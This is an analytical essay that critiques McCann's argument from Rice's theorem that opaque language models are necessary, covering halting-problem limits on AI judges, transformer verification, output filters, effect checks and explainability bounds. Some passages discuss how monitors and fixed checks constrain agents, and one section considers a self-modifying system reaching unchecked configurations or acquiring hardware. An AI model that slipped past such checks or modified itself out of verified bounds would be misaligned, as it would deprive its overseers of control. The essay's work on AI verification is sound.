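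McCann makes a different argument about content. A content filter examines outputs one at a time, and McCann acknowledges that this avoids the question of what a program will ever do. McCann argues that filters still fail because nobody can formally specify "harmful" or "factually correct" for natural language, and hostile users exploit whatever a finite set of rules leaves out. The judge in the running example also examines one reply at a time. So by McCann's account, the obstacle to replacing it with explicit rules is the lack of a formal specification, and undecidability has little to do with it.

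A system that checks effects can also include content filters and carefully trained models, and the guarantee about effects will hold however those components behave. But McCann argues that if a system's parts have direct access to the network, adding filters cannot establish that every action passes through a check.

A case in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a later paper by McCann, shows how much the decidable part can do. An agent handled 200 simulated refund requests and proposed 847 actions. The system allowed 423, denied 312 and sent 112 to a person for approval. The denials were for refunds above the limit and for attempts to read customer records without authorization. When McCann replayed the same proposals with the limit raised from $500 to $1,000, the system would have allowed 89 of the denied actions. These checks need only compare amounts and look up names in lists. They do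 not establish whether a customer deserves the refund or whether $500 was a sensible limit. McCann accepts that a harmful plan will pass if each of its actions is authorized, and treats the correctness of the policy as a separate matter.

The same limit appears when a model writes a new workflow. In *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (2026), McCann's system inspects the workflow as structured data before running it. It checks the permissions the workflow needs, the models it calls, its structure and its estimated cost. One example is a text classifier that proposes a new version of itself, with a more capable model, whenever its confidence falls below 0.7. The system can confirm that the new model is on the approved list and within budget, but not that it will classify text better.

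McCann concedes that a workflow may pass inspection and still behave badly, and calls this kind of inspection the strongest decidable analysis available. The second claim is too strong, because a checker could also run each proposed classifier on a thousand labelled texts, with a time limit, and compare the scores. This test would always finish, and it would give some evidence about the quality of the classifier's judgement without anyone looking inside the model.

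## Does the proof support its conclusion?

McCann applies Rice's theorem to C, the property of answering every factual question correctly, and concludes that no computable function can replace the language model. Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties, meaning those that some computable functions have and others lack. But if no computable function can answer every factual question correctly, then C is trivial and the theorem does not apply to it.

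### Does any computable function have C?

Trivial properties are easy to decide. If no program answers every factual question correctly, then a one-line program that always prints "no" decides C, because "no" is correct for every program.

The usual proof of Rice's theorem fails at the same point. The version in the appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) begins with a function that has the property, and the rest of the proof uses a program that behaves like that function if some computation halts. If nothing has C, no such function exists.

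*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a different proof that also needs such a function. Suppose a program R decides the property, and let *a* be a program that has it and *b* a program that lacks it. We can then write a program that applies R to its own text. If R outputs "has it", the program behaves like *b*, and if R outputs "lacks it", the program behaves like *a*, so R is wrong in both cases. But without *a*, the program cannot make the verdict "lacks it" false, and R may be right.

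To show that C is non-trivial, McCann points to a lookup table with the right answers to a finite list of questions. Answering the questions on that list is a different property from C. Rice's theorem applies to this other property, but the table is then a transparent, computable replacement for the language model on those questions. If instead some function has C itself, Rice's theorem applies to C, but that function is exactly the replacement that McCann wants to rule out.

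McCann may intend a proof by contradiction, which would avoid this difficulty. The proof would assume that a computable function f can replace the language model, so that f has C. Then C is non-trivial, because f has it and the function that always returns "yes" lacks it. Rice's theorem therefore applies, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program has C. These steps are valid, but McCann still has to derive a contradiction to finish the proof, and f can have C without contradiction even if no general test for C exists.

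### From "no test exists" to "no such function exists"

A correct program can exist even when there is no general test for correctness. For example, the successor function takes a number n and returns n + 1. Bédard points out that infinitely many programs compute this function and that no algorithm can recognize them all, but a beginner can write one.

The successor function is easy to compute, but it can be hard to tell whether a given program computes it. Consider a program that receives n, checks every whole number up to n against some unproved conjecture, and returns n + 2 if it finds a counterexample and n + 1 otherwise. This program computes the successor function only if the conjecture is true. A test that worked on all programs would have to settle every conjecture of this kind, but someone who wants to add one to a number can use a different program.

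Rice's theorem doesn't even rule out a proof that f is correct. Fox points out that computer scientists know many particular problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even though membership of NP is a non-trivial property. McCann's own list of related work includes larger examples. One is CompCert, a compiler, which is a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert and proved it correct with the same proof software that McCann uses, even though no algorithm can recognize all correct compilers.

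McCann's more direct argument for a contradiction is that f could decide an undecidable "property G" by simulating programs and judging their outputs. McCann never defines this property. The paper uses a script letter G for the wrapper that checks requests, but that wrapper is an operation on programs, not a property of them.

Perhaps G is C. In that case f must determine whether some program P would answer every factual question correctly. It can run P on "What is the capital of Australia?", judge the reply, and go on to the next question. If P ever gives a wrong reply, f can find it by working through all the questions in parallel. But if P is perfect, the testing never ends. So even a flawless judge of single replies could never use this method to certify a good program, though it could reject some bad ones.

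Other choices of G have the same problem. Until a slow program produces its first output, testing cannot distinguish it from a program that will never produce any. So no finite amount of testing can decide a property to which Rice's theorem applies, however good the judge of the outputs is. If testing can settle G, as it can when G is giving a thousand right answers within a million steps each, then G is decidable and it is unremarkable that f can decide it.

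### A question that no judge can answer

The shorter argument, that a function with C would solve the halting problem, doesn't use the simulation or G, and it repairs the proof that no computable function has C. Writing out the details for a particular judge shows which judges the argument affects.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a program that consults an AI system about itself and then does the opposite of what the system predicts. Let J be any judge that takes a question and always returns a reply. The program D does the following:

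1. Send J the question "Does this program ever stop?", followed by the full text of D.
2. If J replies "yes", loop forever.
3. If J replies anything else, stop.

A standard theorem guarantees that a program can reproduce its own text in this way. J is wrong if it outputs "yes", because D then loops, and wrong if it outputs "no", because D then stops. J can avoid an error by outputting "I don't know", but D then stops, so J has failed to give the correct answer, "yes".

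The proof also applies if J is a language model. Suppose the model has fixed weights, always picks the most likely next word, and has a limit on the length of its replies, so that it always finishes. D is a short script that calls the model and fits easily in a prompt. If the model replies that the script will stop, the script loops. Even if the model was trained on every book on computability and explains the construction accurately in its reply, it cannot correctly say whether the script will stop. If the model replies "no" or "I don't know", the script stops, so a few lines of ordinary code can find the right answer by running the script and waiting.

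A designer could train a new model to answer the question about the old one. Panigrahy and Sharan note that the problem then recurs, because one can write another script that calls the new model. The same happens when the designer of a rule-based judge adds a rule for the judge's troublesome case. McCann is therefore right that adding a parser, an encyclopaedia and a theorem prover to the transparent primitives will never produce a perfect judge of factual questions. Adding a language model won't either, because the enlarged system is still computable and has its own program D.

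The repaired argument establishes a permanent limit, but that limit applies to every computable judge. Panigrahy and Sharan state that their construction does not depend on whether the system is a language model. The argument would favour an opaque component only if that component could compute something that no program can. A true halting oracle would meet this condition, but a language model does not.

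One could also restrict the "factual questions about the world" to exclude questions about programs. That would fit the motivating examples better, since customer-service software doesn't need to determine whether scripts halt. But the halting argument would then no longer apply, and McCann gives no other proof that a computable function must fail on questions about capitals or refunds.

### Judges that are allowed to abstain

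In practice a judge can often decline to answer, and one that declines when unsure may be more useful than one that guesses. Panigrahy and Sharan study what such a system can do. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain, so even a program that always outputs "don't know" is accurate. A group of people *trust* the system if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof or experience. The system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too. Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

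The proof uses D again. Suppose that J is accurate. If J output that D would stop, D would loop, and J's answer would be false. So J does not give that output, and D stops. People who trust J can follow this reasoning and conclude that D stops, but J cannot output the same conclusion without making it false. These people can therefore solve a problem that J cannot.

In this simple case people could also run D and watch it stop, without having to trust anyone. The full version of the proof concerns whether a program stops on every input, which no number of runs can establish. It also covers systems that choose their replies partly at random. The program in this version takes two inputs, a program P and a record of the system's working when asked about P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P always stops, the program runs P on the same two inputs and returns P's output with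 "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0.

If the system could ever give the verdict "always stops" about this program, there would be a record of it doing so. Someone could then give the program its own text and that record as input. The program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front. No finite output satisfies this, so the program would run forever and the verdict would be false. An accurate system therefore has no chance of giving this verdict, which is why the program does always stop.

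Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from an older argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that no machine can match human insight. A common objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan assume only that the system is accurate. I would add that people have no special advantage here. A second program, even one made entirely of readable rules, could give the same short proof about D if it assumed J was accurate.

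The theorem extends to other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a state that someone has designated as harmful, provided that running the system does not itself give a program the property. If the system entered harmful states whenever it ran, every program that consulted it would be harmful, and the proof could not rely on a program that does the opposite of the system's verdict.

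Letting the system express uncertainty does not remove the limit either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that gives probabilities and require only that each be within 0.25 of the true value. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

This is a better theorem than McCann's, partly because every condition is explicit. It also leads to a different choice for the designer. A judge, whether transparent or opaque, can remain accurate and trusted if its users accept that it will abstain on some questions they could settle themselves. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would matter. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and say a limited system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

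### Can a system analyse its own judge?

McCann also bases the weaker claim, that a system must treat its judging component as a black box, on Rice's theorem. But the theorem rules out a method that works on every program, and a system with one judge only has to analyse that judge. Whether it can depends on the judge. A lookup table is easy to analyse completely, but a program that searches for a counterexample to a famous conjecture may be too hard for anyone to analyse.

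A caller, such as workflow software, can also predict how its judge will classify an email by first running a copy of the judge on that email. The copy's reply will match if it uses the same weights and random numbers. McCann defines architectural opacity in terms of static analysis, which excludes running the component. This exclusion matters less than it seems to, because an analyser that has the judge's code and the email can work through the code line by line and arrive at the same reply, whether we call this reading the program or running it.

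This gives the caller one reply at a time, but doesn't explain how the judge would treat all possible emails. Such an explanation may be hard to obtain, but Rice's theorem does not show that it is impossible for a given judge, particularly one with a limited set of inputs.

However, prediction has limits, and one of them concerns speed. Panigrahy and Sharan consider an accurate system that receives a program, an input and a time limit of T steps, and must determine whether the program will halt within the limit. They construct a program that runs the system on the program itself. If the system outputs "does not halt in time", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If the system produced that output well before T steps had passed, the program would stop within the limit and the output would be false. So the system must either take about T steps or output "don't know", even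 though anyone who assumes that it is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program will not halt in time.

It follows that no method can accurately predict every program much faster than running it. But some programs are easy to predict. For example, a program that counts to a billion and then prints 7 takes a while to run, but a person can see from its code what it will print. The theorem doesn't show that a language model is one of the hard programs. Even if it is, the caller in the email example can still predict its output by running a copy first, which takes two calls instead of one.

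Prediction can also fail when the judge receives the prediction. Suppose the software includes its prediction in the prompt, and the judge always gives a different answer. Then no prediction in the prompt can be right. If the software leaves the prediction out, it can predict correctly by running the copy on the exact prompt the judge will receive. The feedback causes the failure, which also occurs when the judge is a single readable rule ("output 'no' if the prediction is 'yes', and 'yes' otherwise") instead of a language model.

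A version of the relative claim does hold for a platform that accepts any component its customers write, since no analyser can work for all of them. But this also applies to components written in ordinary code. Code, memory and call can simulate any register machine, so Rice's theorem already applies to the class of programs that use only these primitives. If a system needed architectural opacity, "call" could provide it by running one of these programs. The relative claim therefore gives no reason to include a language model.

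### What the computer checked

McCann checked most of the surrounding theory with Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. The files contain 454 theorems, but not the Necessity Theorem, which McCann describes as a paper proof. But *The Two Boundaries* lists necessity among the results that McCann mechanized in Rocq, and Mashin's research page describes all the proofs as machine-checked.

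The difference matters because a proof assistant exposes gaps like those in this proof. To formalize the argument as written, McCann would have had to supply a function with property C before applying Rice's theorem, and to define G.

Two of the machine-checked results in the companion paper might still seem to support the theorem. In the first, McCann compares a program that adds one to a counter and halts with a program that keeps adding one forever. Both begin with the same request to memory, so a permission check that receives only this request must treat them alike. This is simply because the check doesn't have access to the rest of the program, though McCann presents it as a consequence of Rice's theorem. A checker that had access to where each program goes after its first instruction would tell them apart. The result is a fair point about what permission checks can do, but it has no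 bearing on whether the missing judgement needs a language model.

McCann's summary theorem also includes the statement that halting is a non-trivial property. This is one of the conditions for applying Rice's theorem to halting, and it doesn't show that any component is necessary.

The other result, that only the reason primitive can issue a model call, follows from how McCann sorts requests into classes. McCann uses the same method to argue that memory is necessary for simulating a register machine, because the chosen translation of "add one to a counter" issues a memory request. But the Rocq files also contain a pure function that takes the counters as an ordinary argument and issues no memory requests. McCann proved that this function gives the same results as the register machine for any chosen number of steps. So a primitive can be necessary for issuing a certain kind of request without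 being necessary for computing the answer.

The same reasoning applies to the language model. A programmer could store a model's weights with the memory primitive and carry out the multiplications with code. The resulting program could return the same replies as the model, and so judge emails exactly as well, but it would lack reason in McCann's classification because it would never issue a model call. It would probably be very slow, and a person would find it no easier to understand than the original. But it would contain only primitives that McCann regards as transparent, which refutes the strong claim if "transparent" is used in McCann's sense.

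A brief search of the web and preprint servers found no published reply to the Necessity Theorem. The only outside commentary it found on McCann's work was Yanjiang's *Building Governance on Sand* (2026), a favourable popular summary of *The Two Boundaries* that does not discuss the theorem. Yanjiang says that a machine has verified every step of McCann's case, including the link to undecidability, but McCann makes the argument from Rice's theorem in prose.

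## Do undecidability results apply to the neural networks in use?

Undecidability results are about idealized machines that can use as much memory and time as they need. A deployed language model has fixed weights, stores each number in a fixed number of bits and receives a limited amount of text. Whether a theorem applies to that model depends on which of these limits the theorem removes.

### A judge with ten tokens of input

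Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The number of calculations in one pass through the layers depends only on the size of the model and the length of the text, so a pass always finishes.

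Suppose a transformer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens judges replies of exactly ten tokens to "What is the capital of Australia?" There are 50,000^10 possible replies, or about 10^47. A program could run the model on all of them, store the verdicts in a table, and use the table to answer any question about the model's behaviour, such as whether it ever labels a reply containing "Sydney" as correct. The same program works for every model of this kind, so these questions are decidable for the whole class. Rice's theorem does not apply, because such models cannot express every computation.

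Nobody could complete the table. A billion computers that each checked a billion replies per second would need about 10^29 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But the obstacle is computing time, and a cleverer method might need less of it, whereas no method can decide an undecidable question.

The table would also leave open whether the verdicts are right, because nobody can list the correct ones without judging the replies first.

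The calling system could in principle work through the arithmetic for each reply and so determine everything this judge does. The judge is therefore not architecturally opaque in McCann's sense, and the relative claim fails for it if the claim is about computability, though it may still hold if the claim is about how much computation is needed.

A finite judge is also wrong about the script that runs the judge to predict whether the script will stop and then does the opposite, if the script fits in the judge's input. But this one wrong answer does not make the judge's own behaviour undecidable.

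### Text of unlimited length

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. Many practical questions have this form. For example, a company may want to know whether its spam filter blocks every message that contains a certain set of suspicious words. The filter fails if it accepts even one such message, so the company needs to know whether one exists. The answer depends on the length of the input and the precision of the arithmetic:

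| Length of input | Arithmetic | Does the transformer accept anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Slightly more bits for longer texts | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens | Any computable kind | Decidable, but NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving one. For NEXPTIME-complete problems, mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. The problem in the third row is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how one writes n. A limit of a million tokens takes only twenty binary digits to write, so a problem that is short to write down can be about very long texts.

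Deployed models fall under the last two rows, since they have a length limit and store numbers in a fixed number of bits. The proof of the first row's result gives each position in the text its own number, along with the sum of all the numbers up to it, and these values grow without limit as the text gets longer. A fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many values, so in a long enough text the model cannot distinguish some positions by number. Fixed precision therefore has much the same effect as a length limit.

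Even a tiny transformer, with only two attention layers, can have undecidable behaviour if its input is unlimited. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) that transformers can count how often each letter occurs in a text and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, a transformer might accept a text with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b", where y is at least 1, exactly when x² − 2y² = 1. It would accept "aaabb", because 9 − 8 = 1. A program that could always determine whether such a network accepts any text at all could also determine whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this for every polynomial equation.

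If we change the 2 to 61, the smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The shortest text the network accepts is then about two billion letters long, so a model limited to a million tokens would never receive it. We can still explain what the network does in one line. Undecidability results can therefore apply to a class of networks that people designed by hand and understand completely, which makes undecidability a poor guide to whether a model is legible.

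Some questions about transformers remain decidable even when input length is unlimited. In some simplified transformers, attention picks out exactly one position instead of averaging over many. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that a program can always determine whether two such models accept the same texts, of any length. Someone who wanted to replace one of these models with a simpler one could therefore check, in principle, that both accept the same texts. In the worst case, this check needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the models, but the paper still calls on researchers to try practical verification methods.

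Such questions remain hard even with a length limit. Suppose a developer wants to certify that a model never produces a certain output, such as a password. If the model can leak the password, running it on a single input that triggers the leak proves this. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that certifying that no such input exists is co-NP-complete, even for models with two attention layers and limited precision. This means no method can certify this quickly for all such models unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

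These are worst-case results about methods that must always give the right answer. A tool that sometimes returns "unknown" can avoid them, and Sälzer and colleagues note that all existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete in this way. An individual network may also be easy to analyse. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that accepts exactly the well-formed strings of brackets, however long. One number in the network tracks whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, and another tracks whether the totals match.

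### Networks that store exact numbers

A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and carries its state from each step to the next. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a version of Rice's theorem for these networks. It implies, for example, that no program can determine for every recurrent network whether it is robust, meaning that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output.

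Their theorem assumes unlimited storage and exact fractions, and it does not require the network to ever stop. Their formal model combines the vector operations of a neural network with all the instructions of a register machine. The proof that the model can compute everything a computer can uses only the register instructions, so it would still work without the matrix multiplication. The theorem is correct, but for this reason it is not very informative about neural networks.

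Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine using only weighted sums and a simple rule, provided it stores exact fractions. An exact fraction can hold unlimited information because its digits can encode the machine's whole tape. Real networks cannot store a tape this way because their numbers have limited precision. A 16-bit number, for example, has only 65,536 possible values.

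Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, built on that result to ask when anyone can reverse engineer a circuit. They were interested in neuroscience, where a doctor might want to treat addiction by changing the activity of as few cells as possible. Under their definition, an agent receives a complete description of a circuit and must produce a short program that takes a desired behaviour and outputs the smallest set of changes to the circuit that would cause it. The length limit prevents the agent from storing an answer for every case.

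They proved that no algorithm can do this for all circuits whose nodes store values from an infinite alphabet, even if the program can be any length. The proof uses the number of changes a circuit needs to have a certain property. If that number is zero, the circuit already has the property. An algorithm that always computed the number correctly would therefore decide whether any given circuit has the property, which Rice's theorem rules out. Gurushankar and Grover showed that even whether a particular node is ever active is undecidable for these circuits.

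With a finite alphabet, the same problems are decidable, because the circuit is then equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Programs can analyse such machines even when their input has no length limit. But the number of states may be enormous. A circuit with 100 nodes that each store 16 bits has 2^1600 possible states, or about 10^481.

Some circuits are much easier. One of Gurushankar and Grover's examples computes the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. With eight outputs, a node one layer before the end affects two outputs, and a node two layers before affects four. To change a certain group of four outputs, the program starts at any of them, steps back two layers, and tests whether a change there has the desired effect. In another example, a message travels along the diagonal of a grid, and the program redirects it by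 finding a short path from the diagonal to the new destination.

These solutions work because engineers designed the circuits with a regular structure. Training a language model does not guarantee such a structure. The finite-alphabet result therefore means that a method for reverse engineering a deployed model exists, but it gives no reason to expect a quick one.

### Long reasoning and tools in a loop

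A language model writes a reply one token at a time, and each new pass takes in the text so far. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore spread a computation over many passes. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers can compute anything a computer can if they can reason in this way at unlimited length.

The proof simulates register machines because attention is good at counting. If the model writes down every instruction it carries out, it can work out a counter's current value from its own text by counting how many times it has added one and subtracting how many times it has subtracted one. It doesn't need to store the value anywhere else. Rice's theorem applies to the class of such models, as long as nothing limits the length of the reasoning.

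Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a model might never produce the token that marks the end of its reply, so developers cut the reply off after a fixed number of steps. An agent adds an outer loop in which software runs the model, carries out any tool calls, adds the results to the prompt, and repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Although each pass stops, the loop may continue indefinitely. For instance, an agent that sorts email might keep searching old messages for a clue about one ambiguous request.

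Tools can also give an agent extra memory. If an agent had unlimited disk space, it could simulate a register machine by keeping the counters in files and choosing one instruction at a time. A ten-line script with the same storage could do this too. The undecidability comes from the loop and the unlimited storage, so replacing the language model with readable rules would not remove it.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole loop that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They argue that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable.

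But knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make questions about its outputs decidable. Take any program M, and write a second program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The second program halts on every input, but it outputs 1 for some n only if M eventually stops, so a general test for whether such programs ever output 1 would solve the halting problem. Similarly, it is undecidable whether a transformer with unlimited input length accepts any input, even though every pass finishes. A step counter makes these questions decidable for an agent because a fixed limit on steps also limits how much the agent can read, which leaves only finitely many cases.

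Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking all the cases would usually take too long, so they suggest a filter. A judge program examines each output of the model, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default instead. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge without anyone having to analyse the model. However, they assume that the judge already exists as a program, and they call defining it the main practical difficulty. If the task is to tell whether replies are true or policies appropriate, they are assuming the part that McCann thinks explicit code cannot supply.

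Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that include a time limit, such as answering correctly within ten seconds, because they are not extensional. Fox suspects that intelligence is such a property, since people would be less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question.

Some such properties are still undecidable. For example, no program can always determine whether a program has an even number of lines and halts on every input. The number of lines is not extensional, but adding a blank line can make it even without changing what the program does, so a test for the combined property could also be used to test for halting on every input. Fox proves more generally that a property can depend on how a program works and still be undecidable.

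### One finite machine or all of them

Whether a real computer halts is decidable if it receives no outside input, because its memory is finite. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. One might conclude that undecidability never matters in practice.

Melo and colleagues reply that checking the first computer would require "a much bigger computer", checking the second would require a bigger one still, and so on. This overstates the memory required. If the first computer has M bits of memory, the second needs M bits to simulate it and roughly M more to count its steps, so it can be about twice as big. The main obstacle is time, since even for 1,000 bits of memory the count could reach about 10^301 steps. The regress can also be avoided, because the checking program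 is short and a person can prove it correct without trying every case.

A more serious reply is based on a theorem about first-order logic, the standard language for statements such as "every object is related to some other object". A program can check whether a first-order sentence is true of one finite collection of objects by trying every combination. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can determine, for every such sentence, whether it is true of all finite collections.

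The proof describes the run of a program as a grid, with moments along one side and memory cells along the other. One can write a sentence that is true of a grid exactly when the grid starts correctly, each moment follows from the previous one by the program's rules, and the program eventually halts. A run that halts fits on a finite grid, so the sentence is true of some finite grid if and only if the program halts. A test for whether the sentence's negation is true of all finite grids would therefore solve the halting problem.

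Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to argue against Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. A program can check a safety property on any single finite configuration of hardware, but no program can check such properties across all finite configurations. Similarly, whether a transformer accepts at least one text of at most n tokens is decidable for every n, but whether it accepts any text at all may be undecidable.

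The argument is sound. It also implies that if a question about texts of all lengths is undecidable, no formula can calculate from a model's size a text length beyond which testers can safely stop looking for failures, because checking every text up to that length would settle the question. The equation with 61 is a small example of how far a search may have to go to find the first case.

A company that deploys a model with a million-token limit does not need a guarantee for every possible length. Gumbau argues that a general guarantee is necessary because a very capable system might modify itself into a configuration nobody has checked. On a given set of servers, though, the system can reach only the finitely many configurations that fit there. The theorem would become relevant if the system could keep acquiring hardware without limit.

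Gumbau also applies Rice's theorem to the changes themselves, and proves that for certain kinds of self-modification no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This goes too far, because a fixed component can enforce a safety property while the rest of the system changes. For example, if a refund agent may rewrite any of its rules, but every request still passes through a fixed check that rejects refunds above $500, we can prove that the agent will never pay more than $500 on one request.

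### Formal definitions of transparency

The theorems so far are about predicting behaviour, and conclusions about explanation require a further step. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy list several dozen limits on AI and mark which have proofs. They mark Rice's theorem as proved but not "unexplainability", and they note that the argument for the latter treats an explanation as a kind of proof. Since then, some researchers have tried to define transparency precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

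*Definability, Compression, and Truth in a Layered Account of Computation* (2026) contains a "Transparency Impossibility Theorem" about a system that makes an assertion and leaves a log of its internal activity during that run. The assertion counts as a hallucination if an outside evaluator determines that it is false. According to the theorem, no program that always finishes can both work out from such logs alone whether the assertion is a hallucination and produce a readable trace of how it reached its answer. The program may not consult the evaluator or an oracle for the halting problem.

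The proof encodes the halting problem in the assertions, so it has the same source as the limit on perfect judges in the previous section and applies to readable programs as much as to neural networks. A log may also not be enough for a simpler reason. Suppose a lookup table lists Sydney as the capital of Australia. Anyone could follow its log to the exact entry that produced the answer, but they would have to consult an atlas to learn that the entry is wrong. The table is transparent in the ordinary sense and still hallucinates. The theorem is about whether a record of a computation can establish truth, which requires much more than letting people follow the computation.

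*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) makes a similarly strong demand. It treats transparency as a label that a formal system applies to its own sentences, and proves that in a sufficiently expressive system the label cannot be both sound and decidable for every sentence. The proof resembles Gödel's and Tarski's arguments about provability and truth. The theorem does not prevent a company from publishing how its software reaches each decision, because doing so does not require a formal system to label its own sentences.

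In *What Syntax Cannot See*, Buono (2026) defines opacity relative to a class of observers. An output is opaque to the class if no observer in it can distinguish the output from random noise. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator turns a short secret into a long string of digits. Its output is opaque to every observer that works quickly, but not to one with unlimited time, which can try every possible secret.

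Buono then proves that no algorithm is opaque to every computable observer. Given an algorithm and its input, one observer can run the algorithm again and compare the results. A match identifies the output as the algorithm's, since a random string would almost never match. Only something that no algorithm produces can escape this test. Buono's example is Chaitin's Ω, an infinite sequence of digits that encodes the answers to the halting problem. In Buono's sense, McCann's formal oracle could be opaque to every computable observer, but the language model that replaces it in a real system could not.

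The same preprint claims to derive P ≠ NP, which remains an open problem, so there is reason to be cautious about the work as a whole. But the argument from running the algorithm again is short and does not depend on the rest. Its main weakness here is the definition, because people who find language models opaque can already tell the models' replies from noise. Buono accepts that confirming an output is not the same as recovering its meaning. Someone who reruns the judge on "Canberra" and gets "correct" again has confirmed where the verdict came from, but still cannot explain how the model reached it.

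## Are there grounds for necessity other than undecidability?

Even if every question about programs were decidable, one might still doubt that anyone could write a readable program that judges replies as well as a language model does. The program might need too many rules, people might be unable to state them, or the result might be as hard to follow as the network it replaced. These doubts support the practical claim that no transparent system of usable size and cost matches an opaque one.

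### How short can a description of good judgement be?

Suppose a shop decides refund requests from ten yes/no facts, such as whether the customer has a receipt and whether the item is damaged. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible cases, and a policy assigns "refund" or "no refund" to each. The shop can always write its policy as a table with one bit per case, or 1,024 bits in total. If it refunds damaged items and nothing else, one sentence can replace the table.

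Most possible policies have no such shortcut. There are 2^1024 of them, but fewer than 2^901 programs of 900 bits or less. Each program describes at most one policy, so fewer than one policy in 10^37 has an exact description that short.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this kind of counting to explanations of AI systems. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Anything shorter must describe a different function, whose output differs for at least one input. An exact explanation of a system's behaviour therefore cannot be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of that behaviour.

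Counting also limits approximate descriptions, which matters because a description that is wrong in one case out of 1,024 would often be good enough. A policy picked at random will agree with a given fixed program in about half the cases, and the chance that they agree in at least three quarters is no more than e^−128, or about 2^−185. There are fewer than 2^151 programs of up to 150 bits, so the chance that any of them matches the policy in at least three quarters of the cases is less than one in ten billion.

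Rao states this result for descriptions almost as long as the table, which is too strong. A program that stores 60% of the verdicts and outputs "no refund" for the rest would be right in about 80% of cases. The counting argument works only for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length.

Real policies are not random, so the argument depends on how much irregular detail good judgement involves, which mathematics cannot settle. The economist Robin Hanson thought it involved a great deal. In *Shared AI Wins* (2008), he argued that AI would need to inherit large parts of what people already know, and that a clever architecture fed with raw data would not be enough. Language models inherited much of that knowledge by training on human writing.

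Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to connect the length of explanations directly to the complexity of the task. They measure a model's surprise at the correct output for a prompt as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that output. They prove that this surprise plus the length of a complete explanation of the model's response to the prompt cannot be much less than the length of the shortest program that turns the prompt into the output. A good model has low surprise, so its explanations must be long when the outputs are complex. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should stop asking for completely faithful explanations and should explain the parts that matter for each application.

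However, the inequality places almost no constraint on a judge. A judge outputs "correct" or "incorrect", and a program that prints either word is tiny. "For this reply, the model outputs 'correct' with probability 0.98" is a short explanation that is completely faithful by their definition, but it doesn't give a reason for the verdict. They point out that counting a network's internal values as part of its output would make the explanations longer, but a different judge could reach the same verdicts without producing those values.

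Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that in practice nobody can compute how complex a real task is. If a short program could write good text, their limit would not matter. They doubt that such a program exists, because text generation worked poorly before large language models.

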